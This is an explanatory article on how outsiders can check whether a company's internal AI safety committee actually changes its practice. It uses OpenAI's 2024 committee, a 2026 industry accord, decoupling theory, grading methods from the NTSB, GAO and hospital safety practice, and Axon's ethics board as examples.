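# Do internal safety committees change what companies do? How to check a promised review

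## What an internal safety committee is, and where its work can stop short

An internal safety committee is a body that a company appoints to review its own safety decisions. Companies often form one after an accident or a public scandal, give it a deadline, and promise to tell the public the outcome. Outsiders mostly want to know whether the company then changes what it does, but the committee's existence and published findings are not enough to show that.

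In May 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, formed a Safety and Security Committee and gave it ninety days to evaluate and develop the company's safeguards. OpenAI (2024) announced that the committee would then take its recommendations to the full board, and that the company would afterwards publish an update on the ones it had adopted.

Several companies have since committed to what was then one company's response. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump at the end of September 2026. The accord, which is voluntary and not a law, covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company is to designate an independent board committee, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The committee receives reports from an internal checking team and an outside auditor, and must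 make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

### Who sits on the committee, and what it can do

The main advantage of a committee of directors is that its members sit on the company's board, which sets strategy, oversees risk and can replace senior executives. Its weak point is the information it gets. Many directors work part-time and rely on what management tells them (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023, *How to design an AI ethics board*), so the committee tends to see summaries and presentations. It usually makes recommendations to the full board, although the board can also let it make certain decisions itself.

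A committee of managers sits inside the company's chain of command. Its members often do committee work on top of another job, and they know whom to ask and which official procedures people ignore. They typically review particular products and launches. DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, for example, played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting protein structures. But senior management can dissolve such a committee at any time, and a member who presses an unwelcome point may be arguing with the people who decide whether to promote them.

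A board of outside advisers is made up of people such as academics, lawyers and campaigners who have an agreement with the company but don't work there. They can speak more freely than employees, but they generally see the least, because the company chooses what to show them and when. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, held two official meetings a year with its board on AI and policing, with some contact in between. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board first, and nine of the eleven members resigned. Google shut down its outside council on AI a week after announcing it.

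Real committees can be mixtures. OpenAI's, at its founding, put four directors (the chief executive among them) alongside five senior technical staff.

Committees differ in how much power they have over a decision. If a committee *advises*, the company hears its view and may go ahead regardless. If it must *approve*, the project can't proceed until it says yes, so an unfinished review holds the project up. If it has a *veto*, the project proceeds unless the committee steps in, so an inattentive committee lets everything through. Company announcements often use words such as "oversight" and "review", which could mean any of these. To tell which one applies, a reader has to find out what happens when the committee stays silent or says no.

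Ethics boards usually only advise. The only one with binding powers that Schuett and colleagues could find in 2023 was Meta's Oversight Board, which can overturn the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. It has that power because of design choices such as a separate legal form. But the power is contractual, so a company that defies a binding decision faces, at worst, a claim for breach of contract. Advisers without binding powers can still publish their views or resign in protest, and employees who agree with them can threaten to leave.

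### Five stages, and one rule that passes through them

Suppose a company's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and a newspaper finds out. The company says it will have a committee review how it tests medical answers. At this point the company has only *promised* a review, which may never happen because the committee could spend all of its ninety days on data security.

Suppose the committee does reach medicine, and proposes that no new version of the chatbot go out until a doctor from outside the product team has tested it and signed a form. The rule is now *recommended*. The board may still shelve it, perhaps because getting the signature would add two weeks to every launch.

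If the board votes for it instead, the company has *adopted* the rule, which means only that the board or management has formally accepted it. The text goes into the handbook, but years can pass before anyone hires a doctor or changes the publishing software to reject new versions without a signature.

The rule is *implemented* once it is in use where the company intended. For example, the company employs a doctor, and its publishing software blocks any version the doctor hasn't signed. Coverage may still be partial, with the rule applying to the company's own app but not to the version it sells to hospitals.

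The committee's work is *effective* if it reduces the harm that prompted it, so that fewer users get dangerous advice. It may fail to do this even when every signature is genuine. For example, the doctor might have forty test questions and one afternoon, while the bad advice turns up only in long conversations that nobody tests.

The company writes the documents that come out of the first three of these stages. Together with its policies and charters, these make up its *stated process*. Implementation and effect show up in release logs, staff lists and accident records, which a company can keep private. These records would show an *operational change*, meaning an observable difference in what staff, systems or products do. The public therefore has less information about the later, more interesting stages. In 2024 OpenAI promised an update on "adopted recommendations", and a company could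 fully keep a promise worded like that without implementing anything.

### Why a company may adopt a process and carry on as before

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why organisations everywhere develop similar departments, job titles and written policies when research kept finding that these only loosely governed daily work. The accepted answer was that formal structure coordinates complicated work efficiently. Meyer and Rowan thought that it also earns legitimacy. Courts, professional training and public opinion shape expectations of what a properly run organisation looks like, and an organisation without the expected parts looks negligent whatever its record. In one of their examples, a firm needs safety rules, a safety department and No Smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces the signs.

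They also explained why the structure diverges from the work. Rules from outside the organisation are too general to fit every job. Following a rule exactly often takes extra time or money, and rules from different sources contradict each other. An organisation that inspected itself closely would create a public record of its own lapses. So it keeps the structure, leaves practical matters to the discretion of staff, and inspects lightly. Sociologists call the result *decoupling*, meaning that a formal policy has little connection with daily practice.

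Outsiders often go along with this. Meyer and Rowan observed that accrediting agencies, trustees and government bodies tend to take an organisation's credentials at face value, because doing so keeps the relationship steadier than inspection would. Decoupling theorists have generally assumed that the policymakers who press for a practice at least mean what they say. *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) questions that assumption.

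Meyer and Rowan list promising reform as one of four partial solutions for an organisation whose structure and work do not match. People can accept that the present is unworkable if they believe in the future, but by promising reform the organisation concedes that its current arrangements are not legitimate. A ninety-day review fits that description fairly well. The promise also gives the company a reason to end the review with something it can show.

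This is a theory supported by examples, many from schools and hospitals, and Meyer and Rowan did not measure how often decoupling happens. They expected it most where outsiders cannot easily judge what an organisation produces, as with research and development units, and less where customers can inspect the goods, as with cars. Safety work is mostly hard to judge, because success means that accidents do not occur.

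A company can also follow a policy faithfully and achieve nothing. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that the usual view of decoupling as a gap between policy and practice had hidden a more common and more consequential gap between practice and goal. The chatbot rule would be an example of the first gap if it stayed in the handbook, and of the second if the doctor signed every form and the bad advice still got out. When it is unclear how an activity produces its result, Bromley and Powell expect monitoring it to make the organisation more complex internally, keep it constantly reforming, and often draw resources away from its core goals.

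*Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) discusses an observation by Michael Power, a scholar of auditing, that one sign of decoupling is a new unit whose job is to manage the audit. The audits take place, but the rest of the organisation works around them. A safety committee can become such a unit, meeting regularly and keeping tidy files while the engineers build products as they did before.

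### Explanations other than pretence

Companies sometimes adopt a policy they never intend to carry out, but a policy can also go unimplemented for several other reasons.

The company may lack the money or the skill. Bromley and colleagues attribute merely symbolic adoption to a lack of "will or capacity", and capacity is easy to overlook. They interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area about strategic plans, which funders often demand. Ninety-three had a plan or were writing their first, though what they called a plan varied enormously. Some nonprofits planned with conviction, while others struggled or failed to put their plans into practice. These were mostly small charities, half of them with budgets under $200,000 a year, so lack of money is a more plausible explanation for them than for a large AI developer. But few people know how to test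 a new AI system for rare dangers, and even a rich company may be unable to hire enough of them.

The delay may be in good faith, since getting new software and staff takes months. Ninety days after a board vote, a company that is working hard can look the same from outside as one that is doing nothing. The difference becomes visible over time, especially if the company has named a date and a person in charge.

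The company's goals may also conflict. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational corporations that had all adopted social responsibility policies. They grouped the firms by industry so that each group included at least one that had carried out its policy and one that largely had not, and they drew on 169 interviews with executives and 190 with outsiders such as campaigners, regulators and unions. Where managers knew much more than outsiders about what went on inside the firm, any gap between policy and practice was deliberate and depended on where managers thought their interests lay. Where outsiders made incompatible demands, the gap was unplanned. Local managers interpreted the demands separately, and practice varied across the firm unless managers broadly agreed on how to read the situation. An executive at a chemicals company told the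 researchers, "we can't manage everything from the center."

The study cannot show how common each pattern is, because Crilly and colleagues chose firms for the contrast between them. It also covers social responsibility in general, not safety committees specifically. It does establish that a gap alone is poor evidence of bad faith. Meyer and Rowan had said something similar. They called the confidence that people show in a formal structure "in no way fraudulent" and thought it often led staff to work harder to make things work out informally.

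The right remedy depends heavily on why the committee's work stopped short. More money will help a company that is short of testers, but one that is only pretending to carry out the review needs an outsider with access to its records instead. The reason matters much less for establishing what happened, since anyone who can see the publishing software can tell that the doctor's signature never became a requirement.

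### The case for having a committee

Bad news often fails to reach the top of a company. Schuett and colleagues imagine an engineer who finds a severe flaw in a system, and a research lead who wants to release the system anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. If staff trust the safety committee, the engineer can report the flaw to it, and the committee can warn directors who would otherwise hear only from management. For part-time directors, the committee may be the only independent source of information.

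Committees also leave records. Meta's Oversight Board circulates minutes to its members within a week of a meeting, and Axon's board published two annual reports. Such records can later show what a company knew and when, even if nobody acted on it at the time.

Depending on its powers, a committee may also be able to veto a release or at least delay it, and a few weeks is sometimes enough for one more test. Schuett and colleagues think an extra layer of defence against catastrophic risks is generally desirable, but they say it is unclear how much it adds where a company already assesses its systems thoroughly. They add that a committee could do harm if other teams check less carefully because they assume it will catch what they miss. They base their reasoning on the design of existing boards and do not measure whether companies with a board cause fewer accidents.

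### What counts as a meaningful policy

From here on, a policy counts as meaningful if it has reached the implemented stage and caused an operational change, meaning that staff, systems or products now do something they did not do before, in the places where the company said they would. A unanimous board vote or a distinguished chair is not enough. Showing the change requires a *baseline*, a dated record of what the company did before the review. Without one, an existing practice could be mistaken for a reform.

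For the policy to be meaningful, there has to be some test result that would lead the doctor to refuse to sign and the company to then hold the new version back. The policy doesn't need to have blocked anything so far. The doctor may have passed every version of the chatbot because every version deserved to pass. Whether the policy also reduces harm is a harder question, and a meaningful policy may turn out not to.

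## Turning the promise and the published update into a checklist

Checking a promised review starts on the day the company announces it. Anyone who waits for the results has to rely on the company's later account of what it promised, which may leave things out.

### Saving the promise and splitting it up

Saving the whole text with its date, preferably in a public web archive where other people can confirm the copy, preserves the original wording if the company later edits the page. OpenAI changed its May 2024 announcement three weeks after posting it, to add the retired general Paul Nakasone to the committee, and marked the change with a date. Another company might move a deadline without noting the change.

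Spoken promises need to be recorded too. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. When OpenAI announced the programme in November, many AI safety researchers thought it fell far short of that promise, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Without a record of what Altman said, they would have had little to compare the programme with.

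The next step is to split the text into separate promises, because a single sentence may contain two or three, with different deadlines or none. For each promise, the checklist should record who has to act, by what date, who will see the result, what the company will publish and what it may withhold. OpenAI's announcement of 28 May 2024 contains four promises.

| Promise | Owner | Deadline | Who sees the result | What OpenAI may withhold |
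|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate and further develop OpenAI's processes and safeguards | The committee | 90 days, so 26 August 2024 | Not stated | Everything |
| Give recommendations to the full board | The committee | The end of the 90 days | The board | Everything |
| Review the recommendations | The full board | None | Not stated | Everything |
| Publish an update on adopted recommendations | OpenAI | None, except that it follows the board's review | The public | Rejected recommendations, and details that OpenAI thinks unsafe to release |

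The ninety days covered only the committee's work and its report to the board, so OpenAI could publish its update months later without missing a deadline. OpenAI also never promised to list the recommendations the board rejected. The first row comes closest to promising a change, since the committee was to "further develop" the safeguards, but OpenAI didn't name any safeguard that had to change by 26 August.

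Newer promises split in the same way. In December 2026 the White House announced dates for the AI accord that six companies had signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the wording. The companies agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by 31 December. These are two promises, and a company either has an auditor on that date or does not. The companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. A company that tries to arrange the meeting and fails has kept that promise. By the same date they are to have "minimum internal standards" for their controls, but the reported wording does not define the minimum.

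### Recording the baseline

The checklist needs a baseline of what the company does now in each area the review covers, written before the review produces anything. For the chatbot company, the baseline would include who approves a new version, how many medical questions the testers ask, whether any of the testers is a doctor, and how many days the last few versions spent in testing. Published test reports, policies and job advertisements will answer some of this. Where there is no public answer, the entry should be "unknown", because if the company later announces that it has "strengthened" that area, nobody outside will be able to tell by how much.

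The baseline also needs a list of changes the company had already planned. Suppose the chatbot company advertised for a doctor in March, the scandal broke in April, and the doctor started work in June. The company could present the new doctor as a result of the review, and only a dated copy of the advertisement would show that the hiring began before the scandal.

### What the wording allows a reader to check

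For any sentence in the published update, it helps to ask what would look different if the company did nothing. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (September 2024), OpenAI wrote that it "will explore more opportunities for independent testing" and "will look for more ways" to explain its safety work. One meeting on each subject would make both statements true. OpenAI also named Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University as the committee's new chair, which anyone could confirm. And it gave the committee, along with the full board, authority to delay a release. That authority is harder to observe, but it could fail visibly, for example if a model were released over the committee's objection.

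Many statements fall in between. OpenAI wrote that it was pursuing "additional staffing" for its round-the-clock security teams. A headcount would show whether the teams grew, but OpenAI gave neither the current number nor a target.

Statements that are hard to check usually lack an owner, a date or a measure. *RCA2* (2015), the National Patient Safety Foundation's guide to reviewing incidents that harmed patients or nearly did, sets hospitals a demanding standard for all three. It tells them to give each action to one person, not a committee, because sharing the responsibility dilutes it. That person needs a completion date and the authority and resources to act. Each action also needs at least one measure. A process measure confirms that the hospital took the action, while an outcome measure shows whether the action worked. For example, if a hospital brings in new technology to get staff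 to use hand gel, its process measure might be 95% compliance across 100 observed encounters between staff and patients over a week. Its outcome measure might be a 20% drop in the infections that staff pass to patients.

By that standard, "we will explore better testing of medical answers" could become "from 31 March, the head of testing will have a doctor test 200 long conversations before each release, and will publish the number that failed". After the next release, a reader could check whether the company had done it.

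Vague wording does not prove a company is being evasive, since sometimes nobody yet knows whether an idea will work. For example, OpenAI wrote that it was "carefully evaluating" a centre for AI companies to share information about cyber threats, which also depends on other companies. Even then, a company can set a date for its decision.

### How two public bodies grade a response

When the update comes out, the checklist should give every recommendation its own line and grade, even if the company didn't list them separately. US law contains a good model of a complete answer. Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation has ninety days to respond to each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the agency that investigates transport accidents. The Secretary must state whether the department will adopt all of it, adopt part of it, or refuse.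 The response must include a proposed timetable for anything adopted and reasons for any full or partial refusal. The public can read every recommendation and response in a free online database. For recommendations about airlines, the Secretary must also report each year on unfinished work and explain any missed deadline. Here too, the ninety-day deadline applies only to responding, not to carrying out the recommendations, but every recommendation must get a response, and the timetables give later readers dates to check.

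The NTSB's *Status Explanation* lists the grades it gives to responses, which show whether a recommendation is still open and whether the response is acceptable. Every recommendation starts as open, awaiting a response. If the recipient plans something that would comply once completed, the NTSB grades the response acceptable and keeps the recommendation open. If the recipient disagrees or moves too slowly, the recommendation stays open but the NTSB grades the response unacceptable. The NTSB closes a recommendation as acceptable when the recipient has completed an action that complies, and it has separate grades for an alternative that meets the same objective and for action that goes further than it asked. It can also close a recommendation as unacceptable, for instance when the recipient never replies or when more letters would not change the recipient's position.

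A recommendation can be closed without being carried out. NTSB (2019) announced that it had closed eight recommendations from its priority list. It closed six after completed action, one after unacceptable action, and one because a newer recommendation, which was still open, had replaced it.

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) grades in a similar way. It requires an acceptable plan to include a written timetable, so "We will explore" without a date would not qualify.

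The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, uses fewer grades: open, closed as implemented, and closed as not implemented. A recommendation stays open if the agency has only a plan or has acted on only part of it. It is closed as implemented only if the agency has carried it out fully or met its intent in another way. Accepting alternatives is fair to an agency that finds a better approach, but the grader has to notice when an alternative is weaker than the original recommendation.

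In its protocols for the agencies it audits, GAO also commits to collecting supporting documents and doing enough work to verify that the agency is taking the recommended action and, where possible, getting the desired results. GAO wrote in a guide for auditors that the benefit of audit work is "not in the recommendations made, but in their effective implementation". The NTSB's definitions, by contrast, depend mostly on what the recipient's response indicates.

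It helps to look up what any such grade means before relying on it. *Data Definitions*, a glossary on the website of the federal inspectors general, defines a recommendation as implemented once management has completed "final action". If management concludes that no action is necessary, final action occurs when it makes that decision. Read literally, the definition would let an office call a recommendation implemented after deciding to do nothing about it. A company that reports "implemented" recommendations should explain which definition it used.

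### Why a completed action may still be weak

In April 2026 the NTSB closed three recommendations that followed a 2022 seaplane crash near Mutiny Bay, Washington, which killed ten people. A missing lock ring had allowed part of the tail's control mechanism to unscrew in flight. The manufacturer rewrote its maintenance manual to give clearer assembly instructions and to have mechanics replace the ring whenever they take the mechanism apart, instead of judging whether the old one can be reused. In response to another recommendation, it told operators that certain seals were not approved parts and asked them to get in touch if they found any. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* presents all three as successes, but they probably differ in strength. Always replacing the ring removes a judgement that mechanics could get wrong, while the message about seals works only if operators read it and check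 for them.

Hospitals have a ranking of safety measures called the *action hierarchy*, which sorts them by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. The US Department of Veterans Affairs developed it in 2001, modelling it on a ranking that industry had used for decades to protect workers.

Stronger actions change the equipment or the process. For example, a hospital can buy tubing that cannot physically connect to the wrong machine, remove unnecessary steps from a procedure, or use a single model of medication pump throughout. Intermediate actions help people act safely without forcing them to. They include checklists, extra staff, computer alerts about drugs that interact, and practice in a simulator. Warnings, new policies and ordinary training are weaker actions. The National Patient Safety Foundation rates a double check of a dose as intermediate if two nurses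 calculate it independently, but as weak if the second nurse only looks over the first one's calculation.

The requirement for a doctor's signature at the chatbot company ranks as weak if it is only a line in the handbook, because it is then just a new policy. It becomes a forced control, which ranks as strong, once the publishing software rejects unsigned versions, although the doctor's judgement remains as fallible as before.

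The foundation accepts that weaker actions are often necessary but considers them unlikely to bring lasting improvement on their own. It wants every review to produce at least one stronger or intermediate action. It ranks "tangible involvement by leadership" as strong, but that category needs care outside hospitals because a company might claim that its new committee qualifies. The foundation's examples include buying needed equipment and balancing workloads, so a committee that only holds meetings should not qualify.

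A completion rate can hide all of this. *Putting the 'Action' in RCA2* rated corrective actions that followed safety events. Of 148 actions, it classed 84 as weak, 36 as intermediate and 15 as strong; the other 13 needed more information. The completion rates were 97.6% for weak actions, 80.6% for intermediate ones and 73.3% for strong ones. Overall, about 90% of the rated actions were completed, but two-thirds of those completed were weak. Fifteen strong actions are too few to show much about how often strong measures are completed in general, but the pattern is what one would expect if weak measures are cheaper and quicker to finish.

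### One scale for progress and strength

A reader can combine these systems by giving each recommendation a number for its progress and a letter for its strength (S for stronger, I for intermediate, W for weaker).

| Grade | What the evidence shows | Stage reached | Closest public category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company rejected the recommendation or has not mentioned it | Recommended | NTSB: unacceptable, or no response |
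| 1 | The company accepted it without an owner, a date or a measure | Adopted | GAO: open |
| 2 | The company accepted it with all three | Adopted | NTSB: open, acceptable response |
| 3 | The company has done part of it, or reports it done without evidence | Adopted, perhaps partly implemented | GAO: open |
| 4 | Records or an outsider confirm that it is in use wherever the company intended | Implemented | GAO: closed, implemented |
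| 5 | Results show that it reduced the harm | Effective | None, though GAO checks results where it can |

A training course that every engineer attended would get 4W, and a software block with an owner, a delivery date and a measure would get 2S. It is better not to average the grades, because enough finished training courses would make up for a missing safeguard in the average.

The NTSB classifies a recommendation as "reconsidered" if the recipient persuades it that the proposal would not work or would create other problems, or if the recipient was already complying before the recommendation came. Both kinds can get an R on the checklist. They stay on the list, but the company gets no credit for a change.

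Each grade needs a date, since a practice can lapse and a company's 4 from last spring may now be a 3. ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), written for hospital risk managers, advises a follow-up meeting within 60 days of the final review meeting and an audit to confirm that staff have kept to the plan for 12 to 18 months.

### Twelve recommendations and four true percentages

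Suppose the chatbot company's committee makes twelve recommendations and the board adopts ten. A year later, the company has implemented six and has evidence that three of those have reduced dangerous advice.

| | Recommendation | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publishing software blocks any version of the app that a doctor has not signed | In use, fewer dangerous answers | 5S |
| 2 | The same block for the version sold to hospitals | Owner, date and measure set, not yet built | 2S |
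| 3 | Remove the feature that suggests drug doses | Board rejected it | 0S |
| 4 | Use one set of medical tests for every product | Done for one product out of three | 3S |
| 5 | Alert users who mention two drugs that interact | In use, fewer dangerous answers | 5I |
| 6 | Checklist for testing long conversations | In use, fewer dangerous answers | 5I |
| 7 | Hire two more doctors | Accepted, no date | 1I |
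| 8 | Practise medical emergencies in a simulation each year | Owner, date and measure set, not yet held | 2I |
| 9 | Have a second doctor test each version independently | Board rejected it | 0I |
| 10 | Train engineers in medical safety | All attended, effect unknown | 4W |
| 11 | Put a warning under every medical answer | In use, effect unknown | 4W |
| 12 | Write a policy on recording complaints | In use, effect unknown | 4W |

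The company publishes only the ten recommendations that the board adopted. It can then choose among four figures, all of them true:

- 100% of the published recommendations adopted (10 of 10)
- 83% of the committee's recommendations adopted (10 of 12)
- 50% of the committee's recommendations implemented (6 of 12)
- 25% of the committee's recommendations shown to be effective (3 of 12)

A reader who sees only the published list cannot work out the last three. They would count six implemented measures out of ten, or 60%, because they do not know that two recommendations are missing. Any percentage in an update therefore needs labels for the total it is a share of and the stage that counts as success.

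The 25% is closest to what the public wants to know, but it may be too harsh. The company hasn't measured whether the warning or the training worked, so neither has been shown to fail. The three effective measures may also have removed most of the danger. Unlike the four percentages, the letters show that the company finished all three weak measures but only one of the four strong ones.

### How an update can mislead without a false statement

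Leaving out rejected recommendations does the most damage, because it changes every later calculation. The company also needs to give its reasons for rejecting them. A US law requires federal agencies to list each audit recommendation with its status. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reviewed the resulting reports in *Disclosing Oversight Recommendations*. The Department of Agriculture's 75-page report appeared to list every open recommendation, but it gave no implementation details for those the department was adopting and no detailed justification for those it was rejecting. It also seemed to leave out recommendations the department had carried out and closed. The hospital guide is stricter. If the chief executive or another senior manager turns down an action, the hospital should record the reason and share it with the review team, so the team can propose an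 alternative.

If an update covers only adopted recommendations, a reader can ask the company how many the committee made in total and record the answer or the lack of one. An omission can be hard to interpret. GAO's *Audit Recommendations* found that some agencies' reports did not mention discrepancies between their records and the auditors', and GAO could not tell whether those agencies had no discrepancies or had never looked. The Department of Commerce avoided this problem by stating that it had none. A company whose board rejected no recommendations can likewise say so in one sentence.

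Old work presented as new is easier to catch, as long as the baseline exists. Verbs and adverbs often show that the work predates the review. In its September 2024 update, OpenAI mentioned test reports that it had "long published" and collaborations that it was "already developing". The company was open about the timing, but a hurried reader could still count both as results of the review.

The third problem is that the deadline applies to the report, not to the change. The signatories of the White House accord have until 31 December 2026 to announce "a process to implement internal controls", so a company could meet that deadline without having any controls in operation. The solution is to give each adopted recommendation its own completion date and to keep checking after the publicity ends. The NTSB monitors each recommendation until it closes, which usually takes several years. A reader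 who stops checking at the ninety-day update will mostly have seen grades 1 and 2.

### When the company cites security

OpenAI promised to publish its update "in a manner that is consistent with safety and security". Such a condition makes sense because a list of unfinished security work would show attackers where to look. Even an item's title, such as "encrypt the backup servers", would reveal that the company has not encrypted them.

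This is a good reason to withhold the description of a weakness, and sometimes to delay publication until engineers have fixed it. It is not a good reason to withhold the whole list, because an attacker learns very little from how many recommendations the committee made or how many the board rejected. The chatbot company could write: "Three of the twelve recommendations concern security and we are not describing them. The board adopted all three on 2 June. Two are in use, and the third is due by 1 December." A reader could put three lines on the checklist, grade them provisionally and return in December.

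GAO handles government secrets similarly. It does not post classified reports on its website, but it generally publishes their titles in unclassified form. Its auditors have a legal right to see classified and commercially confidential records, and must protect them as strictly as the agency they are auditing does. So they can verify actions they are not allowed to describe in public.

A company can ask an outsider to do something similar, but the value of the outsider's confirmation depends on what they can access. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four research organisations would become embedded assessors, who work inside the company with agreed access to its systems, records or staff. Boise State Public Radio reported that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and none could read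 the company's internal messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, said that if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Assessors with that kind of access could still confirm that a software block works if OpenAI shows it to them, but they would have more trouble confirming that staff never bypass it. An outsider who vouches for a withheld recommendation should therefore state which records they read, whom they interviewed without a manager present, and what they asked for and did not get.

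## Judging whether the committee can force a change

The checklist shows how far each recommendation has got. How far it is likely to get depends largely on the committee's power, which a reader can start to assess on the day the company announces the review. Six questions cover most of it:

- Who appoints the members, and who can remove them?
- Do they see a decision before the company takes it?
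- Can they stop it?
- What happens if they say nothing?
- Do they have their own staff and advisers, and can they talk to employees?
- Can they publish their views without permission?

Schuett and colleagues cover most of these in their guide to designing AI ethics boards. They set out a company's options for a board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources, and reason about how each option would affect the board's ability to reduce risk. They conclude that no single design suits every company, that most boards support or duplicate work others already do, and that rules that look like formalities can make a board much more or less effective. They don't measure outcomes, so they can explain why a rule on funding might matter, but not how much difference it makes.

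### Appointment, removal and money

A member whom the chief executive appointed and can remove has a reason to keep quiet about an unwelcome finding. The choice of the first members matters most. The company's directors can choose them, or the company can set up a separate selection committee, as Meta did for its Oversight Board. Schuett and colleagues often prefer a separate committee because choosing members takes time and expertise. They also think a board is more independent if it chooses its own later members. If the company fills every vacancy, it can gradually change the board's direction without dismissing anyone.

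Committee members should be difficult to remove. Schuett and colleagues would require a specific reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and more than a simple majority vote. They would not let anyone remove a member for the position they took on a decision. If a committee's charter has no rule on removal, it is safest to assume that the company can remove members at any time. Renewal matters too, because a member who wants another term may try to please whoever grants it. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms, which can be renewed twice.

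Money can have a similar effect, because a company that funds a board directly can use the next payment as leverage. Meta instead pays several years of funding into a trust, which then funds the board, whose budget was $20 million a year in 2023. A committee of directors doesn't need a trust, but it must be able to hire a testing firm or a lawyer without asking the managers whose work it is reviewing.

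### Seeing the decision in time

The company's announcement or charter should state what triggers a review and who decides whether the trigger has occurred. If the chatbot company's committee reviews only "major" new versions, and the product managers decide which versions are major, the committee will see only the versions the managers choose to send.

Timing matters as much. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) advises other boards to get involved as early as possible, preferably before the company starts designing a product. The company can still change the design cheaply then. By launch week, it has paid for development and may have promised the product to customers, so acting on the same objection costs far more.

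A committee can also receive the right documents in a form it cannot use. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company may withhold information, delay it, or hide the important part in a long document, sometimes without meaning to. They suggest that boards gather some information themselves, through formal requests or informal conversations with employees, and check it against other sources, because management's reports may be too positive and whistleblowers' too negative. They expect internal auditors and outside assessors to provide the most objective information.

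A committee needs its own staff. Part-time members cannot read everything, so somebody has to set the agenda and choose which test results to discuss at length. If that person works for the head of product, the committee is less independent than it looks from its membership list.

### Stopping a decision, and what silence does

A committee with a veto has to act to stop a project, while one that must approve can stop it by doing nothing. The same voting rule can therefore have opposite effects in the two cases. In an example from Schuett and colleagues, a board of ten needs six votes for a majority of all its members, but only four for a majority of those present if seven attend. Suppose seven attend and four of them think the chatbot is unsafe. If a veto requires six votes, the launch goes ahead despite the four objections, but if approval requires six votes, the launch is blocked because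 only three members support it.

Deadlines work the same way. A rule that treats silence as consent after ten days would reward a company for sending the committee a thousand pages on the first day. The notice a committee needs for its own meetings can then determine whether it responds in time. Meta's Oversight Board requires at least eight weeks' notice for an in-person meeting and normally two days for a remote one, so only a remote meeting could happen within ten days.

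It also matters who can overrule the committee. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a contract could let the company's directors override such a committee if they reach the same voting majority as the committee did. The override still leaves a record of who decided to go ahead, particularly if the company has to publish it.

### Publishing without permission

A committee without a veto gets much of its influence from the possibility that the public will learn what it advised. How likely that is depends on the confidentiality agreements its members sign. Some confidentiality is reasonable, because companies won't show unfinished products to people who might describe them to competitors. Readers can check whether the agreement covers the committee's conclusions as well as the company's secrets, when it expires, and whether a member who resigns can explain why.

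Axon's advisers signed limited confidentiality agreements. They could discuss a product once Axon made it public, but not while it was in development or if Axon abandoned it. This let them speak about anything the public might encounter, but it would also have hidden some of their successes, because outsiders wouldn't hear about products the advisers had persuaded Axon to drop.

### Disputes at three technology bodies

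| Body | Formal power | Disputed decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axon's AI and Policing Technology Ethics Board, set up in 2018 | Advice | Face recognition on body cameras, June 2019 | Axon agreed to leave it out, then helped to trial it in December 2025 |
| The same board | Advice | Taser-equipped drones, June 2022 | Axon announced them against the board's advice, nine members resigned, and Axon halted the project |
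| Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, 2019 | Advice | The council's own membership | Google closed it after a week |
| Microsoft and OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, with processes dating from 2021 | Review before release | Test of GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Microsoft reportedly went ahead without the review |

### Axon takes advice in 2019

In 2019 Axon's AI ethics board would have done well on most of the six questions. The company chose the first members, but existing members suggested and ratified later ones. One member acted as a contact for employees with ethical concerns. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, drafted the agendas and prepared material, and Axon paid it $20,000 towards its expenses for this work. The board reported that the company had never refused it information. The board's weakness was that Axon had set it up to give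 advice, "not to formally approve particular products".

In June 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify using it on body cameras. The technology made more mistakes with women than with men, and its errors were worse for people of colour. The board asked Axon to commit to not developing any product that matches faces against a database, whether on cameras or in its online evidence system. According to the Policing Project's *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019), Axon agreed on the day the board's report came out to keep the technology out of its products.

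Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, promised less than the board had asked for. Complex quoted him saying that Axon would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time". He could keep that promise while continuing research, adding the technology to other products, or changing his mind later.

Axon also gave up little by making the promise. It had already told the board that none of its staff were working on adding face matching to a product. There is a case for marking the recommendation R on the checklist, like advice that a recipient was already following. But some people were discussing face recognition on body cameras at the time, and Smith told an interviewer that without the board Axon might have moved forward before it understood what could go wrong. The advice probably led Axon to promise publicly not to sell a product that it was not yet building.

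The promise lasted about six years. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that can match faces against watch lists of about 7,000 people. The Associated Press reported that about 50 officers were taking part and that the police would analyse the matches later at the station, without alerting officers on patrol. Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" and said the technology had become significantly more accurate. EFF, a digital rights group, noted that Axon had kept researching face recognition after its 2019 pause.

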